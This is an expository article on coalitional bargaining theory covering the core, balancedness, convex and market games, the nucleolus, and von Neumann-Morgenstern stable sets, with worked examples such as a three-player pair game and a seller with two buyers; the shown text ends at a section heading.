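# Coalitional bargaining: the core, stable sets and games of offers and responses

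## Players, coalitions and what they can earn

Coalitional bargaining theory is the branch of game theory that studies which people, firms or countries will agree to act together and how they will divide the gains. A player is anyone with a decision to make. A coalition is any non-empty group of players, including a single player, that can make a binding agreement. The grand coalition contains every player. Ray (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Perspective on Coalition Formation*, gives customs unions, cartels and environmental treaties as examples. In each, the members agree on a joint course of action while continuing to compete with outsiders.

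### From a situation to a set of numbers

*Games in Coalitional Form* (Kalai, 2007) starts with an example of three towns that need water purification plants. Building separately, towns 1, 2 and 3 would pay $20 million, $30 million and $50 million. A shared plant would cost $40 million for towns 1 and 2, $60 million for towns 1 and 3, $80 million for towns 2 and 3, and also $80 million for all three. The gain from building together is the total of the separate costs minus the joint cost. Towns 1 and 2 would save $10 million, as would towns 1 and 3. Towns 2 and 3 would save nothing, and all three together would save $20 million.

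These savings are the worths of the coalitions. The worth of a coalition S, written v(S), is the total that S can earn and divide among its members. The function v, which assigns a number to every coalition, is called the characteristic function. Three players can form seven coalitions, so the model describes the situation with seven numbers and omits everything else about the towns.

One number per coalition is enough only if the members can split it however they like. This assumption, called transferable utility, goes back to the book that founded the subject, *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944). Von Neumann and Morgenstern supposed there that everyone in the economy pursues money, and that money is perfectly divisible, "freely transferable" and equivalent to satisfaction. Kalai gives a milder condition that is also sufficient: each player's utility is the value he puts on the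 outcome plus the money he holds, and everyone has enough money to make the payments. When utility is not transferable, as when people can only swap goods that they value differently, a list of all the payoff combinations open to a coalition has to replace the single number.

Most of the theory also assumes that v is superadditive, meaning that two separate coalitions never lose total worth by merging:

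v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) whenever S and T have no member in common.

The usual reason for assuming superadditivity is that two groups that merge can always carry on doing what they did apart. It follows that no way of splitting the players into separate coalitions earns more in total than the grand coalition N, which contains every player. Kalai, like many writers, then sets aside which coalitions will form and asks only how all the players should share v(N), the amount the grand coalition earns. Superadditivity doesn't fully justify this step, because some players may still get a better deal in a smaller coalition.

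An imputation is a candidate division of v(N). It lists one share per player, the shares add up to exactly v(N), and each player gets at least what he could earn alone. For the towns, any three nonnegative savings that add up to 20 form an imputation. Few people dispute these two requirements, but they rule out very little. Giving the whole 20 to town 3 is an imputation, even though towns 1 and 2 could save 10 between them without town 3.

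### Two small games

Two three-player games serve as running examples. In the pair game, a player alone earns 0, any two players earn an amount a, and all three earn 1. Superadditivity requires a to be at most 1. The lecture notes *Cooperative Game Theory* use the same game to introduce the core, the set of feasible divisions to which no coalition has an objection. In the seller game, player 1 owns an object that is worthless to her and worth 1 to each of two buyers, players 2 and 3. A coalition earns 1 if it contains the seller and at least one buyer, and 0 otherwise.

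| Coalition | Pair game | Seller game |
|---|---|---|
| Any player alone | 0 | 0 |
| Players 1 and 2 | a | 1 |
| Players 1 and 3 | a | 1 |
| Players 2 and 3 | a | 0 |
| All three | 1 | 1 |

When a = 1, the pair game is a majority vote over a fixed prize. Kalai illustrates this with a parliament in which a bill needs 50 votes and three parties hold 12, 38 and 49. Any two parties can pass a bill and no party can pass one alone, so in this description the three are equals despite their different numbers of votes. Von Neumann and Morgenstern saw early on that while any two players in such a game negotiate, each has to consider that the other might desert him for the third.

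Lower values of a raise a different problem. Suppose a = 0.8. All three players together can earn 1, or a third each, but any two of them could leave the third out and take 0.4 each. Will all three sign, or will two sign and leave 0.2 unearned? Does the player who speaks first earn more? If a is only 0.2, so that each member of a pair would get 0.1, do the pairs affect the outcome at all?

The puzzle in the seller game is the price. The buyer who fails to get the object may still affect it a great deal, since the seller can turn to him, even though a second buyer adds nothing to what the seller and the first buyer can earn. Von Neumann and Morgenstern wrote that alliances that never form have a "virtual" existence, because they help to settle the terms of the one that does. The buyers may bid the price up to nearly 1, or the buyer negotiating with the seller may be able to hold out for half,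 because starting again with his rival would delay the sale.

In both games, the imputations are all lists of three non-negative shares that add up to 1. When a = 1, the two columns of the table differ only in the worth of the coalition of players 2 and 3, so any difference between the predictions for the two games must come from that number.

### What the classic theory takes for granted

The classic theory assumes that agreements are binding. Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, pictured an umpire who enforces whatever the coalitions have agreed. Ray allows that the enforcer may be a court, social pressure, or the prospect of future dealings. Ray and Vohra (2013), in *Coalition Formation*, use a cartel to separate the problem of enforcement from the problem of formation. They assume that enforcement is solved, so no firm will cheat on the cartel price once the cartel exists. The firms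 must still settle whether to form the cartel at all, and on what shares.

The other standing assumption is complete information, meaning that every player knows the worth of every coalition. Nash made a similar assumption in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950), where each of the two bargainers has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other".

The economist Ronald Coase made a well-known argument that, under these two assumptions, the players must reach an efficient agreement. If they were about to settle for an inefficient outcome, someone could propose a deal that made everybody better off, and nothing would prevent it. For the pair game with a = 0.8, this means that all three sign. Ray accepts both assumptions for the purposes of his book but rejects the conclusion. He argues that a contract may bind perfectly once the players have signed it, but the talks before it are a contest,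 and some players may do better out of a smaller and less productive coalition. Much of the disagreement in this field is about whether he is right.

The characteristic function gives each coalition S a single worth v(S), which also assumes that what S can earn doesn't depend on how the outsiders organise themselves. Von Neumann and Morgenstern secured this by defining worth as what a coalition can guarantee itself even if everyone else sets out to hurt it. Ray shows how badly this definition can mislead, using an example of three identical firms that choose how much to produce. When m independent sellers compete in his model, each earns D/(m + 1)², where D depends only on demand and cost. A cartel of all three acts as one seller and earns D/4, so at least one member gets D/12 or less. If that member left, the other two could flood the market until the price fell to cost, so by the classic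 definition its worth alone is zero and it should accept any share. But flooding the market would wipe out the other two firms' profits as well. If they stay together and compete instead, the market has two sellers and the deserter earns D/9, which is more than D/12.

For cases like this, theorists use a partition function, in which a coalition's worth depends on how all the other players have grouped themselves. Ray still regards the plain characteristic function as sound where the grouping of outsiders doesn't affect a coalition's worth, and he counts voting, exchange and simple bargaining among those cases. The pair game and the seller game are both cases of this kind.

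### Testing a division, or writing out the talks

Given the worths, there are two established ways to predict an agreement. Ray and Vohra call them the blocking approach and the bargaining approach.

A coalition blocks a proposed division by raising an objection, which is another division that it can achieve alone and that makes each of its members better off. In the seller game, suppose the proposal gives the seller and buyer 2 half each and buyer 3 nothing. The seller and buyer 3 can object with 0.6 for her and 0.4 for him. Buyer 2 can then win her back by offering 0.7. The method is very general because it needs no rules about who speaks first, how long the talks last or what happens after a refusal. It also leaves out how the players get from one proposal to the next. Von Neumann and Morgenstern described their own theory as "thoroughly static" and thought a dynamic one would be preferable,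 though premature.

The bargaining approach models the steps of negotiation that the blocking approach leaves out. A protocol sets out who proposes, who responds and in what order, and who proposes after a rejection. In the typical version that Ray describes, a player proposes a coalition and a division of its worth, and the other members accept or refuse. If they all accept, the coalition forms and the remaining players continue without it. If one refuses, a new round begins with the same players. Individuals make every move, whereas in the blocking approach a coalition acts as a unit. The drawback is that the prediction may depend on details of the protocol that real negotiators never specified.

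In such a game, delay must reduce the value of what players receive, or a player could refuse offers for ever at no loss. Models usually do this with a discount factor, δ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value today of one unit received a round later. Patient players have a δ near 1. With δ = 0.9, a unit two rounds away is worth 0.81 now. If a responder with this δ expects to get 0.5 in the next round by refusing, she should accept any offer of at least 0.45 today, which is her acceptance threshold.

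Nash equilibrium is a rule for predicting what players will do when each one's best choice depends on what the others choose. A strategy specifies what a player will offer and which offers he will accept in every situation that could arise. A set of strategies, one per player, is a Nash equilibrium if no player can gain by changing his own while the others keep theirs. Nash proved that every game with finitely many players and strategies has at least one equilibrium if players may choose at random among their strategies.

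Games of offers usually have too many equilibria. In the simplest one, player 1 proposes a split of 1, player 2 accepts or refuses, and a refusal leaves both with nothing. Suppose player 2 plans to refuse any share below 0.7 and player 1 plans to offer exactly 0.7. This is a Nash equilibrium, because player 1 would lose his 0.3 by offering less and player 2 can't get more than player 1 offers. The same reasoning works for any other share, so every possible division is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium.

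*The Work of John Nash in Game Theory* (Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues, 1994), the record of a Nobel seminar, credits the German economist Reinhard Selten with seeing that a Nash equilibrium can contain irrational strategies. If player 1 did offer 0.1, player 2 would have to choose between 0.1 and nothing, so carrying out her plan to refuse would lose her 0.1. Selten's remedy was the subgame perfect equilibrium, in which each player's plan must be a best reply from every point of the game onwards, including points that play never reaches. Player 2 must then accept any positive offer, and player 1 keeps everything. When the concept is applied to coalitions, signed agreements are absolutely binding, but a threat made during the talks counts only if the player would want to carry it out.

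### Nash's programme

The idea of joining the two approaches comes from Nash. The abstract of *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash 1950) already describes two routes to the same solution. The theorist can list general properties that a reasonable agreement should have and deduce the only agreement that has them all, or he can model the negotiation itself as a game without binding commitments. In the 1951 paper, Nash turned the second route into a general proposal, in which the theorist treats each step of the negotiation as a move in a larger game, finds that game's equilibria, and takes the result as the answer to the original problem. The hard part, he wrote, was to find a "suitable, and convincing" model of the talks.

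John Harsanyi, who shared the 1994 Nobel prize in economics with Nash and Selten, told the Nobel seminar that Nash's papers initially led theorists to develop cooperative and noncooperative game theory almost separately, and that interest moved to models of negotiation only between about 1970 and 1980. Serrano, who has surveyed the Nash programme several times, reports that theorists have since built negotiation games for most of the main cooperative solutions, including the core. He names the stable set, von Neumann and Morgenstern's own solution, as the exception. These negotiation games are good evidence that particular procedures lead to particular solutions, but weaker evidence for the solutions themselves, since an equally natural procedure may lead to a different result.

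The main line of work begins with John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 book, which set out characteristic functions and stable sets. Lloyd Shapley and Donald Gillies introduced the core in the early 1950s, and John Nash published his paper on two-person cooperative games in 1953. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein solved a game in which two players take turns making offers, with no limit on the number of rounds. David Baron and John Ferejohn modelled bargaining in legislatures as a series of offers and votes in 1989. Kalyan Chatterjee, Bhaskar Dutta, Debraj Ray and Kunal Sengupta extended Rubinstein's model to coalitions in 1993. In their game, the first player to reject an offer makes the next one, whereas Akira Okada's 1996 model chooses each proposer at random.

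## The core: divisions that no coalition can improve on

The core is the set of feasible divisions to which no coalition has an objection. The idea behind it is older than game theory and goes back to the economist Francis Edgeworth in 1881. He studied traders who can drop one deal and make another, and looked for "final settlements", which no group of traders could improve on by making new contracts among themselves. Serrano (2007), in *Cooperative Games*, regards the core as the natural prediction wherever people are free to form any group.

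Write x(S) for the total that a division x gives to the members of a coalition S. Then x is in the core if

x(N) = v(N), and x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S.

These inequalities mean that no coalition has an objection. If x(S) is less than v(S), the members of S can act alone, give each member what x gave him, and divide the remainder so that all of them gain. If x(S) is at least v(S), they can't all gain by acting alone. Only the coalition's total matters, because utility is transferable.

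In the example of three towns that could share a water plant, towns 1 and 2 can save 10 of the total 20 without town 3, so town 3 can get at most 10. The same argument limits town 2 to 10. The core consists of the imputations that respect these two limits. It excludes giving the whole 20 to town 3, but includes giving the whole 20 to town 1, as well as giving town 1 nothing and the other two towns 10 each.

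### The pair game and the seller game

In the pair game, any two players must together get at least a for a division to be in the core, so the third can get at most 1 − a. Three shares of at most 1 − a can add up to 1 only if 3(1 − a) ≥ 1, which means a ≤ 2/3. The core therefore contains the equal division when a ≤ 2/3 and is empty when a is higher.

With a = 0.2, the pairs only rule out shares above 0.8. With a = 0.6, nobody can get more than 0.4. At a = 2/3, the equal split is the only division left. With a = 0.8, no player could get more than 0.2, and three such shares add up to only 0.6. An agreement among all three players is still efficient, because they earn more together than any pair does, but every division of the proceeds gives some pair a reason to leave.

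In the seller game, the seller can earn 1 with either buyer, which leaves nothing for the other. Since this applies to both buyers, the core contains only the division (1, 0, 0), in which the seller gets a price of 1. Competition between the buyers has this effect because the seller needs only one of them. Suppose buyer 2 is about to pay 0.9 and keep a gain of 0.1. Buyer 3, who has nothing, can offer 0.95, which makes both him and the seller better off. The losing buyer can make such an offer whenever the successful buyer keeps any gain.

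The size of the effect depends on how much the rival buyer values the object. With no second buyer, the core would contain every price from 0 to 1. If buyer 3 valued the object at only 0.8, he would bid no more than that, so buyer 2 would get the object and the core would contain every price from 0.8 to 1.

### When a core exists

With three players, it's easy to see which inequalities to combine. Olga Bondareva in 1963 and Lloyd Shapley in 1967 found a test that works for any number of players. Imagine that each player has one week to spend, and that a coalition S operates for a fraction λ(S) of the week with all its members present, earning λ(S)v(S). The weights λ(S) are balanced if they are non-negative and every player's time adds up to exactly one week:

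for each player i, the sum of λ(S) over all coalitions S containing i is 1.

The Bondareva-Shapley theorem states that the core is non-empty if and only if, for all balanced weights,

Σ λ(S)v(S) ≤ v(N).

In other words, no timetable of part-time coalitions earns more than the grand coalition working full time.

One half of the proof starts from a division x in the core. We multiply each inequality x(S) ≥ v(S) by λ(S) and add them up. On the left, each player's share is multiplied by the weights of the coalitions he belongs to, which total 1, so the left side equals x(N), which is v(N). The right side is what the timetable earns, so it is at most v(N). If any timetable earns more than v(N), the core must therefore be empty.

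The other half uses linear programming, the theory of maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear constraints. In lecture notes from Queen Mary University of London, also titled *Cooperative Games*, the first problem is to find the smallest total payment x(N) that satisfies x(S) ≥ v(S) for every coalition S. This minimum can't be below v(N), since the grand coalition is one of the coalitions, and the core is non-empty exactly when the minimum equals v(N). Every such problem has a dual, a second problem that attaches a weight to each constraint of the first. Here the dual is to find the most profitable timetable, by choosing weights λ(S) ≥ 0 that maximise Σ λ(S)v(S) while the weights on the coalitions containing each player add up to 1. By the strong duality theorem, the two problems have the same optimal value, so the minimum payment equals v(N) exactly when no timetable earns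 more than v(N).

In the pair game, give each pair a weight of 1/2. Every player belongs to two pairs, so the weights are balanced, and the players earn 3 × ½ × a = 1.5a under this timetable. The theorem then requires 1.5a ≤ 1, which gives the same bound as before, a ≤ 2/3. With a = 0.8, the players would earn 1.2 under the timetable. This is also the smallest total that would keep every pair from leaving, so to keep the three together, an outsider would have to add 0.2 to the 1 they earn.

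Shapley and Shubik (1968), in *On Market Games*, note that it's enough to check the minimal balanced collections, those that contain no smaller balanced collection, rather than every possible set of weights. If the game is superadditive, it's enough to check the minimal collections in which every two coalitions overlap. For three players this leaves one condition, that the worths of the three pairs add up to no more than 2v(N). The seller game meets it exactly, since 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. With four players the collections are less obvious. One consists of {1,2}, {1,3}, {1,4} and {2,3,4}, with weights of 1/3 on each pair and 2/3 on the triple.

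The Queen Mary notes apply the test to an expedition that has found treasure, where it takes two people to carry each piece home. If the number of members is even and at least four, the core gives everyone half a piece. If the number n is odd, the expedition can carry only (n − 1)/2 pieces. Putting a weight of 1/(n − 1) on every pair is balanced and gives a weighted total of n/2 pieces, which is more than the expedition can carry, so the core is empty. However large the expedition, one person is left without a partner and will always offer to replace someone for a smaller share.

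### Convex games, markets and votes

For some families of games, theorists know the answer in advance. A game is convex if

v(S) + v(T) ≤ v(S ∪ T) + v(S ∩ T) for all coalitions S and T.

Equivalently, a game is convex if each player adds at least as much to a coalition as he would add to any smaller coalition inside it. Shapley proved in 1971 that every convex game has a nonempty core, and *Cores of Convex Games* (Oyama 2023) gives the proof. Let the players arrive one at a time, in any order, and pay each what he adds to the worth of those already present. Now take any coalition S. When a member of S arrives, the earlier members of S are already there, perhaps with some outsiders. By convexity, he gets at least what he would have added to those earlier members alone. These smaller amounts add up to v(S), so S gets at least v(S), and the division is in the core. Shapley also proved that the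 divisions produced by the different orders of arrival are exactly the corner points of the core, so every other core division is a weighted average of them.

In the pair game, the first player to arrive adds 0, the second adds a and the third adds 1 − a. Convexity requires the third to add at least as much as the second, so a can be at most 1/2. With a = 0.4, the six orders give the six ways of assigning 0, 0.4 and 0.6 to the players, and the core is a hexagon with those corners. With a = 0.6, the game has a core but is no longer convex. Each order of arrival gives the players 0, 0.6 and 0.4, which is outside the core because the first and third players get 0.4 between them but could get 0.6 together. The core is a triangle whose corners are the three ways of assigning 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. According to Kalai, Ichiishi showed in 1981 that if a game isn't convex, at least one order of arrival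 gives a division outside the core.

Market games also always have a core. In Shapley and Shubik's model, traders own money and bundles of divisible goods, and a coalition's worth is the highest total value its members can reach by reallocating their own goods. The model assumes tastes are concave, meaning that a mixture of two bundles is worth at least the corresponding average of their values. Given any balanced weights λ(S), suppose each coalition S finds its best allocation, and each trader receives the weighted average of the bundles he would get in his coalitions. This uses exactly the goods that exist, because each trader's goods enter with weights that total 1. By concavity, the resulting allocation is worth at least Σ λ(S)v(S). The grand coalition can carry it out, so v(N) is at least that large.

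Removing some traders leaves a smaller market, so every subgroup of traders has a core as well. Shapley and Shubik call a game with this property totally balanced, and they prove that every totally balanced game arises from some market. A game can have a core without being totally balanced. In one of their examples, players 1, 2 and 3 play the pair game with a = 1. A fourth player earns nothing alone or with one partner, any three players earn 1, and all four earn 2. Giving each player 1/2 is in the core. But players 1, 2 and 3 have no core on their own, so no market of this kind could produce the game.

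In a voting game, a winning coalition is worth 1 and a losing coalition is worth 0. A veto player is one who belongs to every winning coalition. If a player has no veto, the others can win without him and take the whole prize, so he must get 0 in the core. If nobody has a veto, everyone must get 0, but the payoffs must add up to 1, so the core is empty. If there are veto players, the core contains every way of dividing the prize among them. The seller has a veto in the seller game, but nobody has one in the pair game with a = 1.

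Serrano compares two parliaments of 100 seats in which 51 votes pass a bill. In the first, one party has 90 seats and five parties have 2 each, and the core gives everything to the large party. In the second, the large party has 35 seats and the others have 13 each. The five small parties can outvote the large one and take a fifth of the total each, but the large party can then win over two of them by offering a third each. Some coalition can improve on every division, so the core is empty. *Links Are Not Enough* (2026) applies the veto result to countries negotiating agreements that must fit together. In the core, only the countries that the rest can't do without gain anything.

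### Relaxing the inequalities

When no division satisfies all the inequalities, one remedy is to relax each by the same amount ε. A division is in the ε-core if x(S) ≥ v(S) − ε for every coalition S other than the grand coalition. Here ε can be interpreted as the amount a coalition loses by breaking away. The least core is the nonempty ε-core with the smallest ε.

In the pair game with a = 0.9, adding the three relaxed inequalities for the pairs gives 2 ≥ 3(0.9 − ε), so ε must be at least 0.9 − 2/3, or about 0.233. At that value, only the equal split satisfies the inequalities. The three players can therefore stay together with an equal split if leaving reduces a pair's payoff by at least that much. If leaving reduces it by less, some pair gains by leaving, whatever the division. Telser (1996), in *Competition and the Core*, similarly finds that where a market has no core, a limited charge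 on each firm that trades outside the central market can restore one.

The same calculation helps when the core is too large. In that case ε can be negative, and the least core contains the divisions that leave the least satisfied coalition as far above its worth as possible. For the three towns, the smallest possible ε is −5, and the only division that reaches it saves Town 1 $10 million and the others $5 million each. The towns then pay $10 million, $25 million and $45 million towards the plant.

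The least core may still contain many divisions. In 1969 David Schmeidler proposed the nucleolus, which always selects a single division. A coalition's excess is v(S) − x(S), the amount it would gain by leaving. Divisions in the least core make the largest excess as small as possible. Among these, the nucleolus makes the second-largest excess as small as possible, then the third-largest, and so on.

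When buyer 3 values the object at only 0.8, the seller game needs two steps. If buyer 3 gets x₃, the seller and buyer 2 together have an excess of x₃, and buyer 3 alone has an excess of −x₃. The larger of these is smallest when x₃ = 0, which leaves any price p from 0.8 to 1 possible. In the second step, buyer 2 alone has an excess of p − 1, and the seller and buyer 3 together have an excess of 0.8 − p. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at a price of 0.9.

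The Queen Mary notes carry out this procedure with a series of linear programs and prove that exactly one division remains. If two did, the division halfway between them would have a smaller excess somewhere on the list and no larger excess before it. The nucleolus lies in the core whenever the core is nonempty. The notes suggest reading it as a standard of fairness, which seems right, because an arbitrator might even out the excesses but the definition doesn't explain why self-interested bargainers would.

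### How hard it is to find

Thirty players can form more than a billion coalitions, each with its own inequality, so even listing the coalitions' worths is impractical. Kalai mentions a large consulting firm that wants a formula for sharing profits among its many partners, and judges that the theory is far from offering a solution the firm could easily compute.

A shorter description of a game doesn't necessarily make it easier to tell whether the game has a core. In a graph game, each pair of players has a number, positive or negative, and a coalition's worth is the sum of the numbers for the pairs inside it. A game with thirty players therefore needs only 435 numbers. If none is negative, the game is convex and must have a core. With negative numbers allowed, deciding whether a core exists is co-NP-hard, and *On the Complexity of Core, Kernel, and Bargaining Set* (2008) extends this result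 to every compact way of describing games that can also express graph games. A fast method for all such games would also yield fast methods for a large class of other problems, including checking that a logical formula is true in every case. Particular families of games can be much easier. In a voting game where each party has a number of seats, one only has to check whether there is a party without which the others don't have enough seats to win. For games without such a shortcut, *Approximating the Core via Iterative Coalition Sampling* (2024) finds an approximate answer by using samples of coalitions instead of the full list.

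### Objections to the core as a prediction

Critics complain that an empty core gives no prediction. In the pair game with a = 0.8, for example, neither the equal split nor giving everything to player 1 is in the core. Serrano replies that emptiness is informative, because it shows how fragile any agreement would be. Lester Telser, an economist who has long defended the core as a practical tool, goes further in *Core Theory Finds the Line between Firm and Market* (2016), arguing that an empty core marks a situation that a market can't handle but a firm can.

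Shipping offers a test of this idea. Suppose a voyage costs 1 however much the ship carries, a ship has room for two cargoes, and each of three merchants values having his cargo carried at 1. Two merchants who share a ship gain 2 − 1 = 1. Three merchants also gain only 1, whether they leave one cargo behind or pay for a second ship. This is the pair game with a = 1, and its core is empty. Sjostrom (1989), in *Collusion in Ocean Shipping*, studied liner conferences, the legal agreements through which shipping lines had colluded for over a century. He concluded that the evidence favoured seeing them as arrangements to impose an equilibrium on a market without one, rather than as ordinary cartels. That supports the defenders, though it covers only one industry, and explaining why people build an institution is easier than predicting the shares they'll agree on inside it.

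The opposite complaint is that the core may be too large. For the towns, it allows town 1 anything from none of the savings to all of them. The usual defence, for which Serrano cites Debreu and Scarf (1963), is that as an economy grows by replication, its core shrinks towards the outcomes of competitive trade at market prices. This is little help with only three towns. Shapley and Shubik's *Competitive Outcomes in the Cores of Market Games* (1975) shows that for any division in the core of a market game, some market generates the same game and has that division as its only competitive outcome. So the core is large partly because the characteristic function, which records only what each coalition is worth, doesn't contain enough information to identify the price.

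When the core is small, its predictions can be implausibly sharp. In a market with 1,000 sellers who each have one object and 1,001 buyers who each want one, every buyer is dispensable, so the core gives the sellers all the gains from trade. With two fewer buyers, it gives the buyers all the gains. Few people would expect the loss of two buyers to change a real market that much.

The core also takes no account of what happens after an objection. In the seller game, buyer 2 can answer buyer 3's offer with a better one, so it is unclear why an objection that won't last should count against a division. Ray (1989), in *Credible Coalitions and the Core*, gives a partial answer. He lets a coalition object only if it is credible, meaning that it can divide its own worth in a way that no credible coalition inside it would block. This restriction leaves the core unchanged. Suppose S objects to x but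 isn't credible. Then some credible coalition T inside S can block the division S proposes. T's members would get more than S offered them, which was already more than they got under x, so T can object to x directly.

A further defence is that, when the core is not empty, a sequence of objections can reach it from any imputation. Kóczy (2005) shows this in *The Core Can Be Accessed with a Bounded Number of Blocks*, with a limit on the number of objections that depends only on the number of players. For the result to hold, coalitions must be allowed to object when some members gain and the rest break even. The result shows only that such a sequence exists, and the players may not follow it.

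Ray's argument covers desertions from inside the objecting coalition but not interference from outside it. Platt (2008), in *Spoilers, Blocking Coalitions, and the Core*, gives an example without full transfers in which three players currently get 1, 4 and 1. Players 1 and 3 could leave and get 2 each, so the division isn't in the core, but player 2 would then get 0. The players speak in turn, and if player 1 proposes the new pair, player 2 can offer player 3 a payoff of 3 to join him instead. Player 3 would accept, leaving player 1 with 0. Player 1 anticipates this and makes no proposal, so a division outside the core survives. Platt concludes that a bargaining game can produce exactly the core only if it keeps outsiders from interfering with a proposal or ensures that they lose nothing when a coalition leaves.

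## Stable sets and the bargaining set

Any objection, even one that won't last, excludes a division from the core. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's solution, only objections that lead to an acceptable division count. But the theory is supposed to determine which divisions are acceptable, so the definition has to apply to a whole set of divisions at once.

### Two conditions on a set

One division blocks another if some coalition could use the first as an objection to the second. A stable set is a set K of imputations with two properties:

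- Internal stability: no division in K blocks another division in K.
- External stability: for every imputation outside K, some division in K blocks it.

Together, these conditions mean that K contains exactly the imputations that no member of K blocks. Because this defines K in terms of itself, one cannot test a single imputation on its own and has to propose a whole set, then check it.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern read a stable set as a "standard of behaviour", a custom that everyone in a society knows and accepts. Internal stability means that nobody can use one accepted division to overturn another. External stability means that if someone proposes a division outside the custom, some coalition can overturn it with an accepted one. Nisan (2021), in *What is a VNM stable set, really?*, restates this in terms of shared beliefs about which divisions are plausible. A coalition will leave a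 division for a better one if its members find the better one plausible, but not otherwise.

A single player can never block one imputation with another, because every imputation already gives him at least what he earns alone. The grand coalition can't either, because all imputations have the same total, so one can't be better than another for everyone. In a three-player game, it is therefore enough to check the pairs.

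### Equal splits in the pair game

In the pair game with a = 1, the three equal splits between two players, (½, ½, 0), (½, 0, ½) and (0, ½, ½), form a stable set. The set is internally stable because moving from one split to another makes only one player better off, and blocking takes two. It is externally stable because any other imputation gives at least two players less than ½ each, and they can block it by taking ½ each. If two players each got ½ or more, they would use up the whole prize, and the imputation would be one of the three splits.

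This matches a familiar account of bargaining in which two players form a pair and neither accepts less than half, because each could get half from the third player instead.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern extended the result to many voting games. Suppose that whenever the players split into two sides, exactly one side wins, and that we can give the players weights that add up to 1 in every minimal winning coalition, meaning one that needs all its members to win. Then one stable set consists of all the divisions in which a minimal winning coalition forms and gives each member its weight. The parliament with one party of 35 seats and five parties of 13, which has an empty core, is a game of this kind. The large party can win with two small ones, and four small parties can win without it, so the weights are ½ for the large party and ¼ for each small one. The stable set contains fifteen divisions.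 In ten of them the large party gets half and two small parties get a quarter each, and in the other five, four small parties get a quarter each.

### Discriminatory sets

The pair game with a = 1 has other stable sets in which the players are not treated alike. Fix a share c for player 3, with c at least 0 and below ½, and take all the divisions

(x, 1 − c − x, c), with x from 0 to 1 − c.

Player 3 gets c at every imputation in this set, and players 1 and 2 can gain only at each other's expense, so no pair can block one imputation in the set with another. If player 3 gets more than c at an imputation outside the set, players 1 and 2 have less than 1 − c between them and can both gain by moving to the set. If he gets less than c, he and any other player who has less than 1 − c can both gain by moving to the set. At least one of the other two has less than 1 − c, because 2(1 − c) is greater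 than 1 when c is below ½.

Theorists call these sets discriminatory. Players 1 and 2 bargain over everything except c, and by common consent player 3 takes no part. Suppose c = 0.1 and the current division is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). Players 2 and 3 would both prefer (0, 0.5, 0.5), but players 1 and 2 can then respond with (0.35, 0.55, 0.1), which returns player 3 to his old share. Player 2 ends up with 0.25 more than he had at the start, and John Harsanyi later criticised stable sets for ignoring players' ability to foresee such gains.

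If a is below 1, the pair needs the third player to earn the full amount, and discrimination becomes harder. Owen (1968), in *n-Person Games with Only 1, n-1, and n-Person Coalitions*, found all the discriminatory sets for games in which a coalition earns nothing if it lacks two or more players. In the pair game, his theorem allows a fixed share c only if

1 − a ≤ c < a − ½.

With a = 0.8, the excluded player must get at least 0.2 and less than 0.3. If he got less than 0.2, players 1 and 2 would share more than the 0.8 they can earn without him. If he got 0.3 or more, neither of the others could join him in blocking (½, ½, 0), because that pair would need more than 0.8. When a is ¾ or lower, no share satisfies both limits, so there are no discriminatory sets.

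The three equal splits aren't enough for a stable set at a = 0.8 either, because a pair can no longer give each member ½ on its own. The symmetric stable set instead contains every division (t, t, 1 − 2t) with t from 0.4 to 0.5, together with the corresponding divisions for the other two pairs. At t = 0.4, the pair shares the 0.8 it could earn alone and the third player keeps the 0.2 that he adds. At t = 0.5, the pair takes that 0.2 as well. The members of the pair always get equal shares, but the set doesn't determine how much of the 0.2 the third player keeps.

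### A cartel in the seller game

In the seller game, where the core contains only (1, 0, 0), consider the larger set of divisions

(1 − 2t, t, t), with t from 0 to ½.

Buyers 2 and 3 earn nothing together, so any coalition that blocks must contain the seller and a buyer. Within the set, both buyers lose whenever the seller gains, so no such pair can block one member of the set with another. In any imputation outside the set, one buyer gets more than the other, and the seller and the worse-off buyer can block it. For example, the seller and buyer 2 both prefer (0.7, 0.15, 0.15), which is in the set, to (0.6, 0.1, 0.3). The same argument works in general, because giving both buyers slightly more than the smaller of their two payoffs leaves more for the seller. The set is therefore stable.

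*Lectures on Game Theory* covers the reverse case, with one buyer and two sellers, and gives a natural interpretation of the set. The two traders on the same side of the market form a cartel, bargain together and share the proceeds equally. In the game with one seller, the two buyers can do this because the seller earns nothing if neither buys.

The core leaves no room for such an arrangement, since each buyer can desert the other. At (0.4, 0.3, 0.3), buyer 2 could go to the seller and agree on (0.6, 0.4, 0). But this division is outside the stable set, and the seller and buyer 3 can block it with (0.8, 0.1, 0.1), which is inside. Buyer 2 would end up with 0.1 instead of 0.3. Whenever a return to the set gives the seller more than she got from the desertion, it gives the deserter less than he had before it. A buyer who expects this response has a reason to stay loyal, although the characteristic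 function does not imply that he will expect it.

The buyers can share unequally. Any continuous curve of divisions from (1, 0, 0) to a point where the seller gets nothing is a stable set, as long as neither buyer's share falls when the buyers' total rises. For example, they might split the first 0.4 equally and give everything above that to buyer 2.

Similar blocs appear in larger games. Suppose ten people vote on how to divide a prize of 1, and eight must agree. *Lectures on Game Theory* describes a stable set in which nine of them form three groups of three, members of the same group get equal shares, and the tenth person gets nothing. Three is the smallest number of players who can block the rest, so each group can veto as a bloc.

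### How stable sets relate to the core

Every stable set contains the whole core, because no division blocks a member of the core and a stable set can leave out only divisions that one of its members blocks. One stable set can't be part of a larger one, because members of the smaller set would block the extra divisions in the larger, and members of a stable set can't block each other. So if the core is a stable set, it is the only one.

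Shapley proved in 1971 that the core is a stable set in every convex game. The pair game with a = 0.4 shows why. A division is outside the core only if one player gets more than 0.6. The other two then have less than 0.4 between them, so they can block by taking the full 0.4 and leaving the third player 0.6. The resulting division is in the core.

At a = 0.6, where the game isn't convex, some divisions outside the core, such as (½, ½, 0), aren't blocked by any division in it. Any pair that blocks (½, ½, 0) must include player 1 or player 2, who would need more than ½, but no core division gives anyone more than 0.4. To get a stable set, we have to add three line segments to the triangular core. One runs from (0.4, 0.4, 0.2) to (½, ½, 0), and the other two connect the corresponding points for the other pairs of players. Lucas (1967), in *A Counterexample in Game Theory*, found a five-player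 game whose only stable set is larger than the core, which disproved two conjectures that Shapley had stated in 1953.

### Too many stable sets, or none
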